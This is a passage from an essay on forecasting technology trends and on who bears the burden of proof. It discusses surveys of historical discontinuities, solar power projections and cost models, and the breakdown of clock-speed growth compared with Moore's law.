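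Some jumps can also be predicted. Aeroplane speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but for years aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The ballistic missile is an even better example. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend. Anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted this jump in the 1950s, with the evidence to meet the burden of proof.

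### Why the rate is a loose upper bound

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they don't claim that 12 in 38 is the share for technology in general. AI Impacts calls the figure "a loose upper bound". Other factors could make it too low. For example, some of the trends cover only short periods and may have jumped at other times.

The yearly figure is a less reliable upper bound than the share of trends, because some of the records include thousands of years without a large jump. Eleven of the 14 large, robust jumps came after 1800. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for the other three, each in a different height record. If all 38 trends had data for the 220 years from 1800 to 2020, the 11 jumps would give a rate of 0.13% per trend per year. Many have data for much less of that period, so the modern rate for these hand-picked trends must be higher.

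In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read up on each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had made "big" jumps. Sempere guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

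That guess has a little support. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. The team member also pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump even if jumps are rare.

Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the verdicts rest on one person's reading, and Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. Sempere also thinks AI Impacts' "robust" test is too strict, since it leaves out the fall in European book prices after the printing press. For technologies that do jump, Sempere puts the chance of a jump at about 1% a year, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever is later. Multiplying this by the share of technologies that ever have a large, robust jump,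 rounded to 10%, gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. I don't think the match means much, since the two calculations handle the distant past quite differently.

### How the count depends on the curve and the measure

Warships show how much depends on the assumed curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) reports eleven jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest ships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their weight. This assumes a straight line at first and exponential growth later. But the ships grew faster than an exponential, and a hyperbola fits them better:

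tonnage = (1/(*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. None of the ships is ten years ahead of this curve.

The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in about 1869, so a ship can be ahead of it by at most the number of years left until then. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its tonnage was 416 years early against the exponential and 11 years early, the most possible, against the hyperbola. No one built a bigger ship for about forty years. The hyperbola therefore removes the jumps only by making the later slowdown much more surprising.

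In an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere ran into the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if it is measured by how many times the travel time halved.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one standing at the time.

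| Event | Jump, measured one way | Jump, measured another way |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 416 years (exponential) | 11 years (hyperbola) |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | about 10,000 years (tallest ever) | 54 years (tallest standing) |
| Gagarin's orbit, 1961 | 27.5 years (halvings of time) | 1 year (hours saved) |

Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had no large jumps.

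### Changes in the rate of progress

Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The researchers didn't count the press as a robust jump because their figures were 50 or 100 years apart and too noisy, so a count of robust jumps misses the press's main effect. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the superconductor record went from gaining 0.41 kelvin a year to gaining 5.7.

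In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one sharp change came at the same time as a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but warns that this was a quick observation. The method may explain part of the overlap. The researchers were still comparing new records with the old rate when progress sped up, so the first record or two on the new path would look like jumps. Some jumps were also followed by long periods without progress. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 42 km up in 1918, and nothing went higher until a German V-2 rocket in 1942.

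### Slowdowns and halts

AI Impacts counted only upward jumps. Its method compares each new record with the past trend, and a trend that halts produces no new records to compare.

Egyptian pyramid builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The survey counts the first two of those pyramids as jumps but has no entry for the halt. The halt does account for much of the Eiffel Tower's score as a jump, because it lowers the average rate of earlier growth. The record had risen from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to 169 metres in 1884, an average of 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, the tower's extra 131 metres would have taken more than nine thousand years.

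The airspeed record is a more recent example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds one jump, of 19 years, when the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956. The record had been rising by 16 mph a year before then, and it rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The data end in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set records that still stand, according to Mercer's *SR-71 Blackbird*. Fifty more years at the faster rate would have added about 6,450 mph, and fifty at the old rate would have added 800. A forecaster in 1976 who used the survey's base rate would have been right not to expect another jump, but would still have been wrong by thousands of miles an hour if they had assumed the faster rate would continue.

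Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere counted slowdowns or halts, so neither survey gives a base rate for them. The pyramids and the SR-71 are hand-picked examples, so they show that long halts happen but not how often. A proper count would need a list of trends chosen without knowing how they turned out, and a rule fixed in advance for how long a record must stand before it counts as a halt.

### What this supports as a default for AI

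AI Impacts used its findings as a default. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it calls the chance of any particular large jump "quite low" for a technology we know nothing special about. It then considers arguments that human-level AI is different and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Sempere, starting from a similar base rate, first put the chance that AI ever has a large, robust jump at about 10%, then raised it to 30% and described the adjustment as unprincipled.

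It seems fair to ask for strong evidence from someone who forecasts a hundred-year jump in a particular measure of AI. But this default still leaves room for large, sudden changes, because the survey measures jumps in years of progress and AI moves fast. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending ten thousand times as much would have been a jump of slightly under four years at the rate AI computing was then growing, which is too small for AI Impacts to have counted. At that rate, a ten-year jump would mean an increase of more than ten billion times.

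People also disagreed about which measure of AI to use. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest model four months earlier. Yet its errors in predicting text roughly fit the trend from earlier models. Another commenter argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. If there were a hundred such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a jump each year, the chance of at least one jump would be 9.5% a year. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 0.1%.

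A third commenter thought the distinction almost useless, because anyone who searches enough archives can make an invention look gradual. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, as the arrival of European ships was for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that a survey of 50 technologies had still found 12 big jumps, so the research had not made every invention look gradual. This answers the first objection but not the second, since gradual progress can still surprise people who weren't following it.

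Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, the image competition and the chess ratings, and both end by 2018. The survey gives no base rate for AI progress slowing down or stopping, so it can't show that someone who expects either carries a heavier burden of proof than someone who expects the trend to continue.

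## Solar power: forecasts that extended the trend and forecasts that assumed it would level off

AI Impacts counted jumps but not slowdowns. In contrast, the best-known solar power projections predicted for about twenty years that growth would level off almost immediately, but it continued. Over the same period, two researchers found a way to use the errors of past forecasts to assign probabilities to both continued progress and a slowdown.

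### Two decades of flat lines

The annual *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy, includes scenarios for how much solar capacity the world will add. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections from successive editions against what the world installed. Actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts from the latest figure and stays roughly flat. *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (24/7 Wall St., 2017) quotes Hoekstra as saying that every edition since 2002 had assumed that the industry "would hardly grow or even contract".

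The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, checked the 2010 and 2015 editions, and pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports its findings. The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The actual yearly additions come from PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* and pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), and the running total comes from pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

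| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW by January 2015, over 2,000 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 553 GW added in 2024 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

If yearly additions stay flat, the total grows in a straight line. Each edition therefore predicted, in effect, that exponential growth would become linear in the year of publication, and the date of the predicted break moved forward every year.

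According to pv magazine, a review of all the editions from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections for solar were much too low. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also underestimated solar. In 2019 it projected that installations would top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, less than a quarter of what the world added in 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Hoekstra's chart became well known, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* later used it in an argument about AI.

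### The agency's reply

The IEA answers that none of its scenarios is a forecast. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that one scenario follows laws already in force and another adds measures that governments have announced but not yet passed. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, made the same defence in 2015, saying that the agency bases its projections on the support governments offer at the time and raises them if governments later offer more.

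A conditional projection such as "If policy stays as it is, the world will add 90 GW" isn't refuted when policy changes. But Hoekstra replied in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that this defence works only if governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, and they often didn't.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found the projections puzzling even as scenarios. If policy had caused the past growth, keeping the policy should have sustained it, but the agency's central scenario cut growth to zero immediately. Panels also get cheaper as factories make more of them, so two decades at around 100 GW a year would have lowered prices substantially and presumably raised sales. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* suggests that the agency's model may contain arbitrary limits on how much variable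 power a grid can absorb, though it isn't clear why they would take effect in the first year.

The agency also published actual forecasts, which this defence doesn't cover. In 2012 it forecast that total solar capacity would rise from 70 GW in 2011 to 197 GW in 2016, according to pv magazine's *Global installed PV capacity to hit 230 GW; consolidation will continue* (2012). The total reached about 305 GW, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. The world added about 235 GW in those five years, compared with the 127 GW forecast.

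The IEA now warns against reading its current-policies scenario as "business as usual". It says that for a technology already spreading fast, business as usual would mean that the change continues and perhaps accelerates, whereas the scenario assumes that obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance slow it down. So anyone who treated the flat line as the default, and asked solar's supporters to disprove it, was giving the projection a role that the IEA did not claim for it.

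### Cost as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, take up a sceptic's question: how do we know that a historical trend will continue? They studied costs rather than installations. Let *y*(*t*) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. Their basic model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. This is the exponential trend known for transistors as Moore's law, but with shocks that last. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price rather than from a line drawn through the data.

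To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, which contributes *K*²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats that mistake τ times, which contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. Adding them gives

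variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term dominates at short horizons, so the typical error grows with the square root of τ. When the horizon is longer than the record, the second term dominates and the error grows almost in proportion to τ. A longer record shrinks only the second term. With *K* = 0.15 and a horizon of 17 years, the standard deviation is 1.30 if the drift is estimated from 5 yearly changes and 0.76 if it is estimated from 33. It would still be 0.62 with an infinitely long record.

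### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, polystyrene and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting past data from still earlier data. For every possible year in each record, they fitted the model to the previous six years of costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility so that they could pool the results.

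The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They favour the explanation that part of one year's shock carries over to the next. They added a parameter θ for the carry-over and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors. At long horizons this multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9. Some agreement was guaranteed because they chose θ to fit the errors, but the same value had to fit all twenty horizons.

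Some of the 53 technologies went through structural breaks, meaning that a model's parameters changed at some date. Forecasts made just before those breaks were wrong, and the pooled errors include them. But the pool probably understates how often progress stops. Farmer and Lafond tested whether costs had fallen over each technology's whole record, so a technology that improved for a decade and then became more expensive could have failed the test and been excluded. They also found that progress tended to be a little slower than forecast more than eleven years ahead, though few of their records are long enough to check this.

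### The forecast for solar panels

A solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the drift had been −0.10 and *K* had been 0.15. The expected change in the logarithm of the price over the 17 years to 2030 is therefore −1.7, which lowers the price to 15 cents per watt. With τ = 17 and *m* = 33, τ + τ²/*m* is 25.8, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8, or 0.76. Allowing for the carry-over raises it to 1.03. The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the forecast missed by at least 1.7/1.03, or 1.65, standard deviations. The chance of that is 5%, as Farmer and Lafond report.

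The same calculation for other years gives these results, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Median price | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | 7% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

*Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency showing that the cost of building large solar farms fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year running. The total fall of 88% was faster than the 78% that a drift of −0.10 would give over fifteen years. The comparison is loose, because three of those years came before the forecast and a solar farm's cost includes wiring, land and labour as well as panels. The forecast is also hard to contradict, because its 95% range for 2025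 runs from 5 cents to $1.23.

### What this does to the burden of proof

The method is useful in a dispute about defaults because it forecasts a range of outcomes, with continued progress in the middle and a width determined by past errors. Suppose a sceptic in 2013 expected panel prices to fall at half the old rate or less until 2030. The forecast already gives that a probability of about 21%, so evidence favouring such a slowdown by a little under four to one would bring it to even odds. The sceptic therefore has a real but modest burden of proof, and nobody has to argue about whose view is the default.

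Someone who expects the trend to continue also has a burden of proof. The chance that the average fall in panel prices over those 17 years is within one percentage point of 10% a year is only about 13%. It is therefore safe to forecast that panels will get cheaper, but a forecast that prices will keep falling at close to 10% a year is probably wrong.

Forecasters could treat the IEA's projections in the same way. They can use errors that fall on both sides to decide how wide to make the range. When nearly all the errors fall on one side, the central estimate is also wrong, and a reader of the 2015 edition had good reason to raise its solar numbers before using them.

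### What the method cannot see

The model assumes that the drift never changes. If it does change, the method is slow to detect it. Suppose panel prices had stopped falling in 2013. After five flat years, the price would have been about one standard deviation above the forecast, which is unremarkable. Someone who then updated the estimate would have averaged five years of no change with 33 years of falling prices, and would still have forecast a fall of about 9% a year. The price would have had to stay flat for 32 years to leave the original forecast's 95% range.

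So we can use the method to estimate how often such forecasts go badly wrong, but not to tell that this one is about to. For that we would need to know of a cause, such as a new tariff or a material that can't get any cheaper. Farmer and Lafond offer their forecast as a benchmark for others to beat, and don't claim it is the best possible. That seems the right role for it. A forecaster with a detailed model of the solar industry should have to show that the model makes smaller errors than a random walk.

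The method also covers only cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy, at 42.5% a year, and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The extrapolation was much too high. Solar now meets about 9% of electricity demand, according to pv magazine. If electricity still accounts for about 40% of energy use, as it did when they wrote, solar supplies under 4% of all energy and would have to grow more than fivefold in about a year to reach 20%. The IEA's optimistic scenario at the time looks much too low, because it had solar at 16% of electricity in 2050, and solar is already more than halfway there with 24 years to go.

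### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, found that it fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of to the calendar:

log of cost = constant + ω × log of cumulative production

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that the cost of solar panels falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production (ω = −0.38, and 2^−0.38 ≈ 0.77).

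They compared the two laws in hindcasts on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true future production figures. The difference was small because, if the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a steady *r* each year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost has a constant drift of ω*r* a year. For solar panels, *r* was 0.318 and ω was −0.38, which gives a drift of −0.121, the same as the drift they measured directly.

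The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. Suppose the world has built 3,000 GW of panels and builds another 600 GW each year. After ten years the total has tripled, and Wright's law predicts that the price will fall by 34%, while a constant drift of −0.121 predicts a fall of 70%. Someone who believes Wright's law should therefore treat a slowdown in installations as evidence that costs will fall more slowly.

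The strength of that evidence depends on whether producing more panels causes their cost to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, since lower prices also lead people to buy more panels. They mention research on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, was not growing exponentially.

### Installations and costs in 2025 and 2026

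Growth in installations has slowed. According to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, additions grew by 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that for 2026 the IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% from 634 GW, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. Totals for 2025 range from about 605 to 664 GW because organisations count differently and revise their figures. The industry group SolarPower Europe calls the expected fall the first in over twenty years, while Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) puts the last one in 2018.

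The main cause is a change of rules in China, which installs more than half of the world's new panels. Since June 2025, new Chinese solar farms have had to sell their power at market prices, which are far lower than the prices they used to get. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change and connected 111 GW in May 2025 alone, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. BloombergNEF expects China to add 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW. SolarPower Europe's figures from June imply that the rest of the world will install about 14% more than in 2025, so China accounts for the entire global fall. But sunny countries elsewhere increasingly have the same underlying problem of more power at midday than they can use, and Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the glut has spread to Brazil and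 much of Europe.

American solar panel prices rose by 35% in the three months before new import measures took effect on 4 December 2026, while European prices fell. A tariff has little to do with what panels cost to make, so the American rise isn't a sign that the cost trend has broken.

Total capacity is still growing by almost 20% a year, down from about 32% a year between early 2022 and early 2026, when it tripled. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect additions to recover from 2027, but only to roughly the 2025 level by 2030, with the IEA forecasting 632 GW and BloombergNEF 658 GW. These forecasts again have additions levelling off, but they have better support than the earlier ones because installations have fallen and the forecasters can identify the cause and the month it began. The long record of low forecasts is still a reason to expect more than 632 GW, though a weaker one than it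 was a year ago. In August 2026 BloombergNEF expected 649 GW for the year, and by the end of November it had cut that forecast by 93 GW.

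## Computer chips: clock speed stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing

Forecasts about computer chips show how much it helps to know a cause, as solar forecasters now do. Engineers have predicted the end of two trends from physical limits on how small a chip's parts can get and how much heat it can shed. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, stopped its steep rise in 2004, about three years after the clearest warnings. The number of transistors on a chip is still growing, despite decades of announcements that the growth was about to stop.

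### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast, known as Moore's law, to a doubling every two years. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, Intel's architecture chief, found that the number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years.

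Moore's law doesn't cover speed or heat. For those, engineers relied on a rule now called Dennard scaling, from *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). If every length in a transistor and every voltage applied to it shrink by the same factor, the electric fields inside stay the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one but switches faster. The researchers built transistors with dimensions a fifth of the usual, and their measurements agreed closely with the rule.

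The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the frequency. Lengths shrink by a factor *k*, usually about 1.4, with each generation of chips.

| Multiplied each generation by | Voltage falls by *k* | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| Voltage squared | 1/*k*² | 1 |
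| Frequency | *k* | *k* |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | *k*² | *k*² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | *k*² |

If the voltage falls with each generation, a chip can have twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without getting hotter. When the voltage can't fall, the heat from each square centimetre about doubles every generation.

Engineers never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Manufacturers kept chips from overheating by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mostly while switching, which cut a processor's power about tenfold. After that the voltage fell, but designers also raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed, by splitting the work into shorter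 steps. The industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, reports in *System Drivers* (2001) that frequency had been doubling each generation while voltage fell by only 15%. At those rates, according to the formula, power per unit of area doubles every generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 0.1 volts increases leakage tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). At that rate, a transistor with a threshold of 0.2 volts leaks about a hundred times as much when off as one with a threshold of 0.4 volts.

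Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the relationship depends on temperature, not size. Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the transistor would then switch more slowly. In chips released around 2004, which ran on 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage was already a significant part of total power. Lowering both voltages further would have increased the power needed for a given speed.

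The insulation under the gate had also become too thin. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), it leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick. A new insulator containing hafnium eased the problem in 2007, but clock speeds didn't resume their old growth.

Dennard and colleagues had pointed out the first kind of leakage in 1974, writing that this part of a transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired". They had identified the mechanism thirty years before it mattered, but did not predict when it would.

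### Forecasts of 10 and 30 GHz

In 2000 the fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 1 GHz (a billion cycles a second). AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted 8 to 10 GHz within five years. In August 2001 Intel's Paul Otellini said the Pentium 4 design would reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). Gelsinger forecast 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

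Gelsinger had a reason to make a high forecast. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated twenty years of data and forecast a processor of more than 250 MHz for 2000, which was too low by a factor of at least four. Readers of the solar projections should have raised their next forecast after such a miss, but doing so with clock speed went badly wrong because the voltage reductions that had made the growth possible were about to stop.

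In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next desktop processor. Otellini blamed heat for what he called "a hard right-hand turn" in the company's plans and said, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. That autumn Intel also dropped its fastest planned Pentium 4, which left its top speed at 3.8 GHz. Its PC processors had started at 5 MHz in 1979, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, so their clock speed had grown about 30% a year for 25 years. At that rate Intel would have passed 60 GHz by 2015, but a reader commented under AnandTech's article that year that the closest anyone had come to 10 GHz was an AMD chip at 5 GHz.

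Gelsinger also forecast a billion transistors on a chip by 2010, which was if anything too cautious, since Intel's largest server chips had over two billion by then. He extrapolated transistor counts and clock speed in the same sentence, but only the clock speed trend broke.

### The people who warned of it

Gelsinger's talk also gave one of the best warnings, that "business as usual" would soon require impossible amounts of power. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his prediction that, without a change of design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. The roadmap published that year predicted that clock speed would stop doubling every generation, and that processors designed in the old way would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than twentyfold by 2016.

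Yet the roadmap's table, which Kahng (2002) presents in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, projects clock speeds of 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. To reach those speeds, the supply voltage would fall to 0.4 volts and the threshold voltage to 0.003 volts, with leakage a thousand times higher than in 2001. The committee had therefore identified the right problem but assumed that manufacturers would find a way around it. It also correctly dated the break in the trend to the 2004 generation, but it expected clock speed growth to slow to the rate at which the transistors themselves improved, and growth nearly stopped instead.

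Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the project's tensions. Suppliers used the roadmap's numbers as targets, so those numbers are weaker evidence of what engineers believed than they appear to be. The IEA's solar numbers have a similar limitation because they described a scenario. Even so, the roadmap committee was slow to abandon its numbers. In 2006, two years after Intel had changed course, its new edition still had 20 GHz by 2012.

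### Several slower processors on one chip

The industry's remedy was to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, as both Gelsinger and the roadmap committee had suggested. If two cores each run at half the frequency and half the voltage, their combined power is 2 × *C* × (*V*/2)² × (*f*/2), a quarter of what one core uses at full frequency and voltage. The two cores do as much work as that one core if the software can divide the work between them.

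Halving the voltage was no longer realistic in 2004, but Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that with a small reduction, two more generations of shrinking could put four times as many cores on a chip for the same total power, with each core about 32% faster. Intel planned to sell multi-core versions of all its products in volume in 2005, and IBM and Sun Microsystems had taken up the idea earlier. Programs that can't be split across cores benefited less. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the years after 2004 as "a new era of modest improvement" for work that runs on a single core.

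### The announced ends of Moore's law

Moore made the first good forecast of a break in Moore's law, giving a cause, a date and a new rate. According to Semiconductor Digest, he attributed past gains to smaller features, larger chips and cleverer layouts. In 1975 he judged that layouts had almost no wasted space left, so he expected that source of growth to run out in four or five years and the doubling time to rise from one year to two.

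Later forecasts were often less specific or wrong. In the late 1990s, when commercial chips had features of 250 nanometres, Hand wrote in *Photonics Will Assist Next Lithography Tool* that printing chips with light would probably last one or two more generations, down to 130 nanometres. A decade later, manufacturers were still printing chips with light, and the features were far smaller. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) discussed the end of Moore's law by pointing to clock speed and performance, which had levelled off in 2004, although Moore's law is about neither. The roboticist Rodney Brooks declared in 2017 that the law had ended after fifty years.

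In September 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Moore's law was dead, and Gelsinger, by then running Intel, said it was "alive and well". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes both, along with a remark by Intel's Mark Bohr that the law's end "is always 10 years away". Huang and Gelsinger each had a commercial interest in his claim, since Nvidia designs chips that get much of their speed from their architecture, while Intel's business depended on making transistors smaller.

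They could disagree partly because the law's name covers several measures, some of which have slowed. New generations used to come every two years, but TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, took about three years to go from volume production of its 3-nanometre generation in late 2022 to its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. (These names are labels, and the transistors are much larger.) By many industry estimates, the cost per transistor has barely fallen since the early 2010s, though Intel has disputed this. Microsoft's *The end of Moore's law?* adds that each generation costs more to develop, so manufacturers have to sell more chips to pay for it.

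Transistor counts have stayed much closer to their earlier trend than clock speeds have. Doubling every two years from the 42 million transistors of the first Pentium 4 in 2000 gives 172 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced that year, has 208 billion. But it consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each with 104 billion transistors and nearly four times the Pentium's area. The transistor count is therefore ahead of Moore's law if we count the whole package and somewhat behind if we count one piece. Transistor density has doubled about every two and a half years.

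### The forecaster in 1995

In an online argument about the future of AI, one participant imagined someone in 1995 predicting that Moore's law would continue. The participant conceded that this was a fairly confident prediction but thought the burden of proof lay more with whoever expected a break, or at least that it was unclear who bore it. The other participant replied that Moore's law does have an end, that we can estimate roughly when from the size of atoms, and that it would be silly to trust the line to keep going up.

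A forecaster in 1995 could have used the size of atoms to estimate when chip features would have to stop shrinking. Chips then had features of about 500 nanometres, and feature size halves every two generations. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* cites the width of the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, 0.546 nanometres, as a limit. Features would reach that width after about 20 generations, in 2034 if each generation lasted two years and in 2054 if each lasted three. If transistors instead stop working at ten times that width, features would reach the limit after 13 generations, in 2021 or 2034.

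So physics gave an approximate end to the trend, somewhere between 2021 and 2054. This is very strong evidence against a forecast that features will keep shrinking at that rate until 2100, but almost no evidence about 2005, so a person in 1995 who predicted a halt within ten years needed some other reason. Gott's rule would have given the thirty-year-old trend a 75% chance of surviving those ten years. In 1995, Moore reviewed the record in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* but declined to extrapolate it, leaving the future "up to you" and warning that staying on the same slope doesn't get any easier.

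The 2001 argument about power was much stronger than the argument about the size of atoms because the limit was close. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 that year used about 75 watts. If power doubled with each generation, the next generation, two or three years later, would reach the 150 watts that Otellini considered unsellable. The exact limit hardly matters, because a limit of 300 watts would have delayed the problem by only one more generation. A tenfold uncertainty about the limit set by the size of atoms moves the date by 13 to 20 years.

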